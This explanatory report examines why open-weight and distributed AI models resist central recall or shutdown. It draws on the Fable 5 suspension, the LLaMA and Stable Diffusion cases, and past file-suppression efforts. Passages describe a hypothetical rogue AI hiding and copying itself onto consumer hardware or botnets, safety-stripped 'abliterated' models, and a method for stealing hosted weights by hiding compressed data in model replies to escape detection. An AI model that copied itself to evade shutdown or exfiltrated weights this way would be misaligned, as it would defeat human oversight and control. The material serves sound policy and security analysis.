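# Why widely distributed AI models cannot be recalled or switched off centrally

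## What a central switch-off would have to reach

A modern AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish it, and people download it onto machines in many countries. A company that holds the only copies of a model can turn it off, but no company or government can do the same once thousands of people have saved the weights.

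Developers produce a model's weights by training it, which means feeding it text and other data and adjusting these numbers until the outputs are good. This takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model, when a computer loads the weights into memory and uses them to calculate a reply to the user's input. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation, but running it takes a single cluster of only a few. An authority therefore has to find a large industrial site to prevent a training run, but may have to find a single server to prevent inference.

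Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to be able to stop AI development and expects that they will need to. An earlier MIRI report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), introduced the usual terms. An "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means of halting on demand, and a "Halt" is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has good grounds for thinking that it can safely resume. In a coordinated halt in the plainer sense, several governments or companies order or agree on a simultaneous stop to running AI models. This goes further than some of MIRI's own plans. The regime in *The Closing Window* would restrict training but let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that none is yet catastrophically dangerous.

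### Hosted models and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A hosted model is one whose weights stay with the developer or its chosen cloud partners. When someone sends such a model a question from a phone, the text goes to a data center, where software checks the account and the model name, filters may screen the request, and a group of chips calculates the reply and sends it back. The phone never receives the weights. The route is often longer, because firms build hosted models into internal tools and automated agents that send requests without anyone logging in, but it always ends at machines that the developer or a partner controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do there: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.

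One of these levers was used publicly in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards that went only to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, after learning of a method for getting around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

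A source at Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time that Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, found that he still had access at 9:01 p.m. and ran a script that sent the word "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57, but the next attempt, a minute later, returned an error message with advice to use an older model. For this user, access ended within about a minute, but more than four and a half hours after the letter and nearly nine after the call. "Withdrawn in minutes" therefore describes only the final switch-off, because most of the process was argument and preparation.

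The cut also reached the companies that resold the model. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across its Copilot programming tools the same day and left the other Claude models running. Amazon Web Services confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1, about 18 days after the cut. The versions on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds were to follow separately.

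In its statement, Anthropic objected to the government's "recalling a commercial model". The word fits only loosely, because a recall removes or disables every copy already distributed, and Anthropic's customers had never held a copy. The company only had to stop serving requests, and since it kept the weights, it could start again when the order lapsed.

Suspending Fable 5 seems to have done little to keep people from producing the exploit demonstration in the report behind the directive. Anthropic tested other models, and every one it tried could produce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, publishes weights for anyone to download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that Fable 5 added nothing new, and the finding concerns one routine demonstration, not everything Fable 5 can do.

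### Open-weight and on-device models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its license. Suppose a small firm downloads one and installs it on a server it rents abroad. When an employee asks the model a question, that server computes the reply. The model's developer plays no part in the exchange and need not know it took place. If the developer also offers a hosted version of the model and shuts it down, the firm's copy will keep working. Only the firm, the server's owner, and whoever supplies the building with power and a network connection could stop the exchange. A government can compel any of them within its jurisdiction to do so, provided it knows which server to look for.

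*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* states that a developer loses all control over each copy of a model that someone downloads. The new holder can train the model further for another purpose, merge it with other models, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and pass the result on. The paper concludes that the most capable models should stay closed, but it accepts that open weights bring real benefits below that level, such as private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers. Hardly anyone disputes its description of how developers lose control, and a reader can accept that description without accepting the policy.

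An on-device model runs on the user's own phone or computer. Such models are often open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model file. In November 2026, for example, Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his laptop. Once the file is on the disk, the laptop can process a request without using a network. Only the person with the laptop, or someone who takes it away or keeps it from being charged, can stop that request. Phone makers can change or remove the models they ship with their products through software updates, but a file that a user has downloaded independently isn't tied to those updates.

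### Deleting, disabling or depriving

An authority that wants to stop a widely distributed model can try to delete the copies, disable them from within, or deprive them of the hardware, power or connection they need.

Deletion would require a list of everyone who holds a copy, access to every place they might have stored it, and proof that nothing remained. No such proof is available even in the easiest case, a dangerous model that was never released. Barnett considers a developer that wants to show other states it has destroyed such a model. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across many chips and saves numerous intermediate versions, and someone, perhaps the developer itself, could have extracted a copy before any inspector arrived. He calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". If the weights had gone to a limited group, the authorities might prevent further spread,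 but he thinks they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. The weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

Disabling a model from within would require a mechanism that the developer built in before release and that the holder could not remove. Weights are data that cannot contact anyone or check for permission by themselves, and the user controls the software that runs them. One proposal is to make models that run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked or copied file is of little use elsewhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the technological readiness of some three dozen such measures and gives this one the lowest grade, reserved for ideas that lack a functional prototype or have important aspects still undefined.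 Even a working mechanism would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

The remaining target is the hardware that runs the model, which an authority could shut down without finding the file. It would need to know where the capable hardware is, have power over whoever runs it, and keep it idle for as long as the halt lasts. The effect also depends on which resource the authority cuts, because losing the internet connection makes a rented server useless to a distant customer but doesn't affect a model on a laptop. In the same grading, monitoring or restricting chips at the data center level gets the highest mark for readiness, meaning that there is no technological hurdle, and doing the same for consumer computers gets the lowest.

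Readiness in this sense does not include legal authority. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. The order against Fable 5 was an export-control measure, used because Congress had created no power to halt an AI system. Perez's proposals include an emergency authority to order interruption at the infrastructure layer, since control over AI agents is split among many actors and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. This is a sensible proposal for clouds and data centers, but it would do less to stop a model running on a laptop.

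A system spread over many machines can still be controlled. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about AI services that run across several data centers, organizations and countries. Stopping one instance stops the others only if they depend on it or someone can interrupt them too, but isolation boundaries, coordinated authorization and shutdown procedures can keep the whole service under control. These measures require an operator who designed the network and still runs it. A bank running an open-weight model in ten data centers could shut down all ten, but the thousands of unconnected people who downloaded the same file have no common operator who could do the same.

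An appendix to the paper by Barnett and colleagues gives the most direct account of what an emergency would involve. It covers a rogue AI system, one that acts on its own or that an attacker is using. The first step is to find the hardware, for instance by tracing an IP address. In the optimistic case, the system has spread to a few data centers that the authorities can easily locate. In the pessimistic case, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and tracking them down "could be very difficult or effectively impossible". To slow the spread, the researchers suggest identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and online work platforms, all of which a rogue system might use to acquire resources. Shutting the systems down is a last resort, and is "relatively technically straightforward" if they are contained in data centers. If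 a system has spread widely over personal computers, the researchers consider it unclear whether a shutdown is technically feasible at all. They name shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and pervasive cyber weapons as approaches for further research.

This is an initial list in a short workshop paper, without estimates or tests, so it deserves limited weight. "Straightforward" refers to the technology and leaves aside whether governments would agree to act. The scenario also differs from ordinary use of open-weight models. A rogue system might hide and copy itself, which a student with a laptop has no reason to do, and many lawful users would obey an order to stop. Still, the admission about personal computers comes from people who want a halt to be possible and so have good reason to look for a way.

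### Two separate questions

The effect of a coordinated halt depends on two quantities. The first is remaining compute, the computing power that can still run AI after the halt. The second is remaining capability, the ability of the best model that someone can still run. A halt can reduce one far more than the other, so remaining capability cannot be inferred from remaining compute alone.

Adding machines increases how many requests an AI model can serve but, for the most part, does not make it more capable. If a halt stopped 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, the remaining one percent could serve roughly one percent of the earlier requests. But any surviving cluster with enough memory for the best open-weight model would give answers of the same quality, because it would be running the same weights. To make that model unavailable, a halt would have to reach every copy with adequate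 hardware to run it. For this reason, Barnett thinks that governments might have no workable way to stop people from using a dangerous model once its weights are public, if an unmonitored cluster is large enough to run it.

The public can also lose access to capable models while the chips keep running. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the public lost one of the most capable models in existence, and no data center had to close. A halt that reached only hosted models would have the same effect on a larger scale, leaving the best open-weight model as the best one available, whatever happened to the chips.

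The two quantities are partly linked, however. Many current models give better answers when they run for longer on a problem, which Barnett discusses as inference scaling, and he notes that dangerous amounts of it might be feasible only on large clusters. Someone with one surviving server may have the same model as before but much less computing power to use on each question. Fewer copies can also run at once, which matters for a task such as searching a great deal of software for flaws but hardly at all for producing a single good answer.

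## How model weights spread and why the copies cannot all be found

A developer that releases an open-weight model usually uploads it to a hub, a website that stores model files and lets people download them. The best known is Hugging Face, which reported growing to 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Alibaba runs another, ModelScope, in China. Each model has a page called a repository, which holds the weights, often split into several files, and the settings that software needs to load them.

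Deleting the repository stops further downloads from that page but leaves existing copies untouched, and their holders can pass them on. Some upload the same files to another account or hub, creating a mirror. Others share them by torrent, which lets people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it. A torrent link identifies the file by a fingerprint of its contents, so it keeps working as long as someone is sharing a complete copy. Companies also build weights into apps and server software, whose buyers may not know which model they have installed. Backup programs make more copies, sometimes on disks that stay unplugged for years.

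Many of the copies in circulation are derivative models, made by altering the original weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a new layer of organizations between the original developers and the users that quantize the major models (store each weight in fewer bits to save memory), train them further or repackage them. A quantized model keeps most of the original's ability, but it is a different file with a different fingerprint, so a scan for the original would miss it.

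Some derivatives are made to remove the original model's safety training. Hundreds of these "abliterated" versions appeared after OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel), and those are only the ones that people chose to publish. *Public Safety*, a chapter of the NTIA's US government report on open weights, warns that such changes may be difficult to monitor unless the person uploads the result, and adds that the release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), which supports releasing some advanced models openly, also says that open weights come with "no undo button".

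### Counting the copies of one model family

Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family, but published totals for them differ widely. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads. It also said it had released more than 460 models, from which others had made over 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's count, published a day earlier, was 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 and 151,448 derivatives, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. In the same count, Google's models had 418 million downloads and Meta's had 227 million.

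Much of the gap may come from what each side counted. CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, explains that Alibaba's total is cumulative and covers all platforms, while Hugging Face counts only its own site. Nobody outside Alibaba seems to have checked the larger number, so the smaller one is the better guide. Even that one is growing quickly, with people adding roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, according to the Hugging Face report as quoted by Constellation Research.

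None of these totals is the number of people who hold a copy. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts requests for certain files on its own servers and receives no extra information from the user. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* adds that the totals are not deduplicated by user. One programmer can therefore account for many downloads, and so can an automated test that downloads the model again each time it runs, as Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* notes about the 3 billion figure. A single download can also supply a whole university, and the hub has no record of what happens after that. Counts of derivatives are also an uncertain guide to the number of copies, since some derivatives are small add-on files that do nothing without the original weights.

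An authority could demand the hub's access logs, which might identify many of the first downloaders where the logs still existed and the network address could be traced to a person or firm. The logs would not identify anyone who got the file from a mirror, a torrent or a colleague.

Most models are far less popular than Qwen. According to the spring report, about half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the top 200 account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. The prospects for recalling a rarely downloaded model are quite different from those for recalling a popular one.

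### How long copying takes

The size of a weight file is roughly the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) multiplied by the bits used for each. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes one terabyte, about the size of the largest open models. One with 27 billion parameters takes 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 14 at 4 bits, which fits in the memory of a single good graphics card. The table gives the time to copy each kind of file, assuming the connection runs at full speed throughout, though real connections rarely do.

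| Route | 15 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Slow home connection, 20 megabits per second | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4.6 days |
| Ordinary broadband, 100 megabits per second | 20 minutes | 22 hours |
| Fast fiber, 1 gigabit per second | 2 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| External solid-state drive, 1 gigabyte per second | 15 seconds | 17 minutes |

One person can download even the largest models in hours or days, and they spread faster when recipients share them. If everyone who has a one-terabyte model passes it to one new person a day, which ordinary broadband is just fast enough to allow, one copy becomes more than 8,000 in thirteen days. To stop a release by taking down the original page, an authority would have to act before the first few downloads finished.

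### The arithmetic of a recall

Suppose N people each hold a copy, and each deletes it with probability p, independently of the others. Each copy survives with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of survivors is N(1 − p). All the copies are gone only if all N people delete theirs, which happens with probability p^N.

Ten thousand holders is a small number for a popular model. If each independently deletes the weights with probability 0.999, which would be extraordinary compliance, the expected number who keep them is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The chance that no copy survives is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045, which is one in 22,000. An even chance of complete recall would require a deletion probability of about 0.99993, or one failure for every 14,400 holders. With 200 holders, a probability of 0.999 gives an 82 percent chance of complete recall, so recalling an obscure model might work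 if someone could identify the holders.

Assuming that each copy is deleted independently can make a full recall look less likely than it is, because real copies come in clusters. A company with a hundred copies on its servers will probably delete all of them or none. If the 10,000 copies belong to 100 organizations with 100 copies each, and each organization complies with probability 0.999, the expected number of survivors is still 10. But the chance that none survives rises to 0.999^100, or about 90 percent, because any survivors now come in groups of 100.

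In other respects the simple model greatly overstates the chance of a complete recall. It assigns every holder the same probability of deleting, p, when in practice a few people will refuse whatever the penalty. If 9,990 holders are certain to delete and 10 are certain not to, the average is again 0.999, but a complete recall is impossible. The model also treats the number of copies as fixed. An announced recall may lead people to make more, and anyone who keeps a copy can upload it again for those who deleted theirs. The most important complication seems to be the holders who will never delete, because they prevent a complete recall even if everyone else complies.

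Neither of the best-known attempts to withdraw an AI model from circulation came anywhere near the compliance in this example.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on February 24, 2023. It let only approved researchers download the weights, under a license that prohibited commercial use. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of all four models, roughly 220 gigabytes. Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, the code-hosting site.

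Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process and that it would keep sharing models with researchers. It also asked Hugging Face to remove a copy that a user had uploaded. Later in March, it sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a short script by the programmer Shawn Presser that downloaded the weights. These requests could make the model harder to find on two large websites, but they had no effect on the torrent, which people were sharing from their own computers.

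By then others were building on the leaked files. On March 10 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. The makers of Vicuna, a chatbot trained from LLaMA, at first released only the differences between their weights and Meta's. These were useful only to people who already had Meta's weights, as many did. Converted copies of the LLaMA weights later appeared on Hugging Face under an account called huggyllama, with a note restricting them to users Meta had approved. In July Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

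Meta relied on notices to websites, and there is no sign that it pursued individual downloaders, so the episode is weak evidence of what a determined government could do. It is better evidence that weights can leak even when sharing is limited. Meta knew whom it had approved and had bound them by a license, but one recipient, or someone with access to a recipient's files, was enough to spread the weights. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on European privacy guidelines, says that released weights cannot be withdrawn, whether the developer publishes them or gives them to a known partner. It concludes that any assessment of released weights has to rest on evidence gathered before release.

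### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion is an image generator developed by university researchers in Munich, the New York company Runway and the London company Stability AI. Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property, but soon dropped the request. The main file was about 4 gigabytes, and the model ran on many home graphics cards. Hobbyists built thousands of variants from it.

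In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links from which Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data came, included links to more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. It recommended ending distribution of models based on version 1.5 where feasible, unless they had added safety measures. At the end of August 2024 Runway deleted its Hugging Face repositories, including the one for version 1.5. It told the Associated Press that this was a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained.

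After the deletion, many programs that fetched the model from Runway's address failed for anyone who had not already downloaded it, until a maintainer changed the address. But the weights remained easy to get. A mirror appeared on Hugging Face under the name stable-diffusion-v1-5, with a notice that it had no connection with Runway, and Hugging Face's own documentation began using it in examples. Variants also remained available on Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

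Runway seems to have made no attempt to remove other people's copies, so it withdrew one source rather than recalling the model. Hugging Face could have blocked the mirror but chose to host it. If a hub had complied with a removal order, the model would have been less convenient to obtain, which might have mattered a good deal to casual users, but the hub could not have deleted the copies already on people's disks. Other suppressed files, such as music and decryption code, have often survived in similar ways.

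### Why deletion cannot be verified

Deletion is hard to verify even for a model that, unlike those two, never left its developer. Barnett points out that training leaves many copies and intermediate versions behind. Developers save these versions, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not ruin the run. A run that saves one every four hours for two months produces about 360 of them. The last few dozen may be nearly as capable as the final model, and each could be on a storage system that has its own backups.

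Barnett argues that even tamper-proof logs of everything the developer did with the weights would not let an inspector rule out unrecorded copies, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct weights from a chip's physical side effects, such as its power use or electromagnetic emissions. The developer would find this much easier than an outsider, since it owns the hardware.

Cryptography helps with the narrower problem of proving that a known device has changed its copy of a model. In *ZK-APEX* (2025), a device alters its model to remove the influence of certain training data, then produces a mathematical proof that it did so correctly, without revealing the weights. The old version may still be on the device, however. *ZK-APEX* does not solve this problem, which it treats as a separate and difficult one that often requires trusted hardware. Even a perfect solution would cover only known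 devices. An inspector can fill a disk with random data and read it back to confirm that nothing else is left on it, but this does not show whether an undeclared disk holds another copy.

Copies are hard to rule out partly because finding a single file proves that one exists, while no equally simple observation proves that none does. Arms inspectors face the same problem with hidden stockpiles, but warheads require special materials, whereas model weights can be stored on an ordinary terabyte drive. Barnett therefore recommends, at a minimum, monitoring the inference of any developer that creates a catastrophically dangerous model and continuing to watch for signs of copying. A government that wanted only to reduce the number of copies could settle for much less, but this demanding standard is probably right for two rival states that each fear the other has kept a secret copy.

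### Stealing the weights of a hosted model

A hosted model can also become a distributed one if someone steals its weights. An employee with physical access needs only a drive and about 17 minutes per terabyte (see the table above). An outside hacker has to send the weights over the network without anyone noticing, which is much slower. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) calculate how much slower this is and how much compression would help the thief.

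They assume that the attacker has already broken into the server and must hide the stolen data in the model's ordinary replies to accounts the attacker controls. The theft takes as many days as the size of the compressed file divided by the amount of hidden data that can leave each day. Their example model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. At the upper end of their assumptions, the attacker has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the output for hidden data. If each account receives ten pages of text and one image a day, the theft takes 118 days. Compressing the weights to one thirty-second of their size cuts this to less than four days. With text alone, the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with it.

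The researchers also assume a fixed 0.1 percent chance of detection per day, so the formula for the chance of escaping notice has the same form as the one for recall, with days in place of holders. For the text-only service without compression, that chance is 0.999^6,000, or about 0.25 percent. Compression raises it to 83 percent.

A thief can compress a model further than ordinary quantization does, because the stolen file doesn't have to run efficiently. Even a badly damaged file can be repaired later with further training, at a small fraction of the original cost. Brown and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, compressing it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After repair, it scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. The same training applied to random weights gave a score no better than guessing, so the knowledge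 came from the compressed file.

The larger model they tested, Qwen2-7B, fared worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 at 1.52 bits, although it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The estimate of under four days assumes half a bit per parameter, lower than anything in these tests. The researchers report that they could closely reconstruct the weights of Llama 3 70B at a tenth of a bit, but they did not fully evaluate the result. The claim that theft could take days instead of months is therefore plausible but unproven for models of the size that matters. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a busier attacker is easier to catch.

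One of the simplest defenses against weight theft is to limit how much data a server can send. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes also checking the model's replies for hidden messages, and estimates that this would lengthen a theft from two days to more than a year. The paper acknowledges that the scheme detects such messages but does not prevent theft, so it would have to be one defense among several. Brown and colleagues prefer a watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and on which server a copy was made. The watermark survived a round of further training in their test, but they did not try to remove it deliberately. Investigators could use such a watermark to find where a leaked file came from, and perhaps to close the leak, but anyone who had the file could still use it.

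## What happened when authorities tried to suppress copied files and code

Courts, police forces and companies tried to suppress copied files long before anyone published the weights of an AI model. Their results are easier to judge against three separate aims: eliminating a file, so that no copy is left anywhere; making it rare, so that few people hold it or come across it; and making it inconvenient, so that a determined person can still get and use it, but only with more time, skill or legal risk. An order that completely fails to eliminate a file can still achieve much of what the people behind it wanted.

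### Small files that people wanted to spread

In June 1991, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, appeared on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and Arthur, the science correspondent of *The Independent*, reported that exporting it without a license carried up to 51 months in jail. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years while people kept copying the program. The prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charges or an explanation. By then, PGP was available worldwide on the internet, according to *Zimmermann case dropped* in The Irish Times.

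The file's wide spread is only one possible reason the government did not prosecute Zimmermann. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* called the law unenforceable for that reason, and they pointed out that anyone could ship the same code abroad in print. In *News Release*, Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested instead that his client might not have broken the law at all, or that the government might have feared a ruling that posting a program on an American site was not an export. He also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal. The controls did restrain companies, which had offices to search and products to sell. Until the government relaxed the rules around the end of the decade, American firms gave foreign customers web browsers with deliberately weak encryption.

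DeCSS, a small program that removes the copy protection from DVDs, met more organized resistance. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, wrote it with two people he met online, and it appeared on the internet on October 6, 1999. According to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), lawyers for the film industry sent 66 letters to website operators and internet providers that November, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December, the industry had found DeCSS, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries, and about 93 of those were still up. It then sued the operators of every such site it could identify. Opponents handed out disks at the courthouse, printed parts of the code on T-shirts and held contests for new ways to spread it.

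The lawsuits reached opposite results, mainly because they rested on different laws. In California, the body that licensed the DVD protection claimed that DeCSS disclosed a trade secret. In January 2000, a judge barred the defendants from posting it, but the Court of Appeal reversed the order four years later because the licensing body had not shown that there was still a secret to protect. In New York, eight film studios sued under a 1998 federal law against tools for breaking copy protection, which does not depend on secrecy. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a permanent order that barred Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, from posting DeCSS on its website or knowingly linking to other sites that had it. The trial judge had been troubled by the objection that such an order was futile, but he issued it because he reasoned that defendants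 could otherwise escape any order by getting enough other people to break the law too.

Enforcing a law may be justified even if it doesn't remove the file. Copies of DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, remained easy to find, and free media players such as VLC later included code that did the same job. The law worked better against businesses. In 2004, a court ordered 321 Studios, an American company, to stop selling its DVD-copying software, and the company closed within months.

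AACS, the system that protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, was designed to let the film industry respond to a leaked key by making new discs that would not play with it. In early 2007 hobbyists published a key, only 16 bytes long, that unlocked most existing discs when used with suitable software. That spring the organization that licenses AACS sent websites letters demanding its removal. *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007), a post from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, describes how some content and whole sites disappeared, and how thousands of people reposted the key in response. Digg, a popular site where users recommended web pages, complied with its letter and deleted posts until its users revolted, according to Princeton CITP's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key*.

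Estimates of how far the key spread vary widely. In *The HD-DVD key fiasco*, Metzger (2007) reported about 50,000 Google results for the key's opening digits on May 2, while Zuckerman (2007) reported 320,000 pages the same day. A student project page at Stanford University (2007) gave more than 1.24 million. These counts are unreliable because Google's totals are rough and the searches may have used different wording, but even the smallest is far more than anyone could pursue by sending letters.

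Blacklisting the key worked better, though not for long. New discs that the leaked keys could not unlock arrived about three months after the first player key leaked, partly because a license promised player makers ninety days' notice. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reports that SlySoft, a company in Antigua, had secretly extracted another key and began using it in its copying software days before the new discs went on sale. The old key also still worked on discs people already owned. Michael Ayers, who chaired the AACS group, told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that the group wanted to limit copying until it could disable the vulnerable players, and to show that it would respond to an attack. Delaying copying for a few months was a reasonable aim, but the letters probably worked against it by making the key famous.

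On May 5, 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas group, published plans for the Liberator, a single-shot 3D-printed plastic handgun. Three days later the US State Department demanded that the group take down the plans and nine other sets of files, which it claimed were restricted technical data under arms export law, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay* (Macpherson, 2013) reported that the group withdrew the files the next day. By then, by the group's own count, people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. Popular Science (2013) noted that many of those downloads had come through the hosting service Mega and that copies were also on The Pirate Bay, a Swedish file-sharing site. The Pirate Bay refused to remove them, and Illinois Public Media reported that they became the most popular files in its 3D-printing category.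 Cody Wilson, the group's founder, told Forbes that removing all the data from public access might be "an impossible standard" (reprinted in Smithsonian Magazine).

Defense Distributed settled with the federal government in 2018, but some states moved to restrict files for 3D-printing guns. That year, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute them to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). A federal appeals court rejected the group's challenge to the law in February 2026. Krause wrote that the case raised new questions about how the constitution protects computer code (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). The court found that code can be protected speech, but that the group had not supplied enough facts to show that its own code was expressive (Bloomberg Law, *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*,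 2026). Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to review the case in August (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*).

None of this litigation stopped people from releasing better designs. In 2020 a European designer released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can build without regulated parts, and fighters in Myanmar's civil war have used it. The need for a printer, other materials and some skill has probably limited home gunmaking more than the removal order did.

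### Blocking and closing file-sharing sites

File-sharing sites provide better evidence about use, because economists have measured what people did after losing access. Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang studied three rounds of British court orders that made internet providers block piracy sites. They compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with those who had used them little or not at all. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly turned to other piracy sites or found ways around the block, and their use of paid services did not measurably rise. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 increased affected users' visits to paid streaming services by about 12 percent. After providers blocked 53 sites in November 2014, visits to those sites fell by about 90 percent, affected users' total piracy fell by 22 percent, and visits to paid streaming services rose by 6 percent.

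The blocked sites stayed online with all their files, and anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, could still reach them. The rounds of blocking seem to have had different effects because they left different numbers of substitutes. When one site was blocked, users could try another, but when dozens were blocked, many people apparently decided that paying was less trouble.

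Closing a site's servers goes further, because it removes the files stored there. In January 2012 US authorities shut down Megaupload, a file-hosting company that prosecutors said accounted for four percent of all internet traffic. In *Gone in 60 Seconds* (2014), Danaher and Smith estimated the effect on film sales by comparing countries where the site had been more popular with those where it had been less popular. They estimated that digital sales and rentals for three major studios were 6.5 to 8.5 percent higher over the 18 weeks after the closure than they would have been otherwise. The same films remained available elsewhere, so the gain came from making unauthorized copies less convenient to get.

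Other studies found weaker or mixed effects. Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017) looked at cinema revenue after the same closure and found a benefit only for films that opened in many theaters. The average effect was negative, perhaps because pirates had been telling paying viewers about smaller films. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) followed German internet users after police closed kino.to, a large streaming site, in 2011. Piracy fell, but new sites soon replaced kino.to, and the audience spread across more of them. The film industry has given money to the Carnegie Mellon research group behind the British and Megaupload studies. Both studies appeared in peer-reviewed journals and used sound methods, so the funding calls for some caution about their exact percentages but doesn't justify dismissing them.

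### The Christchurch video, Emotet and Tornado Cash

On March 15, 2019, a gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. According to the company, fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, and the video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. By then someone had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload, but as many as 300,000 others appeared at least briefly before they were removed.

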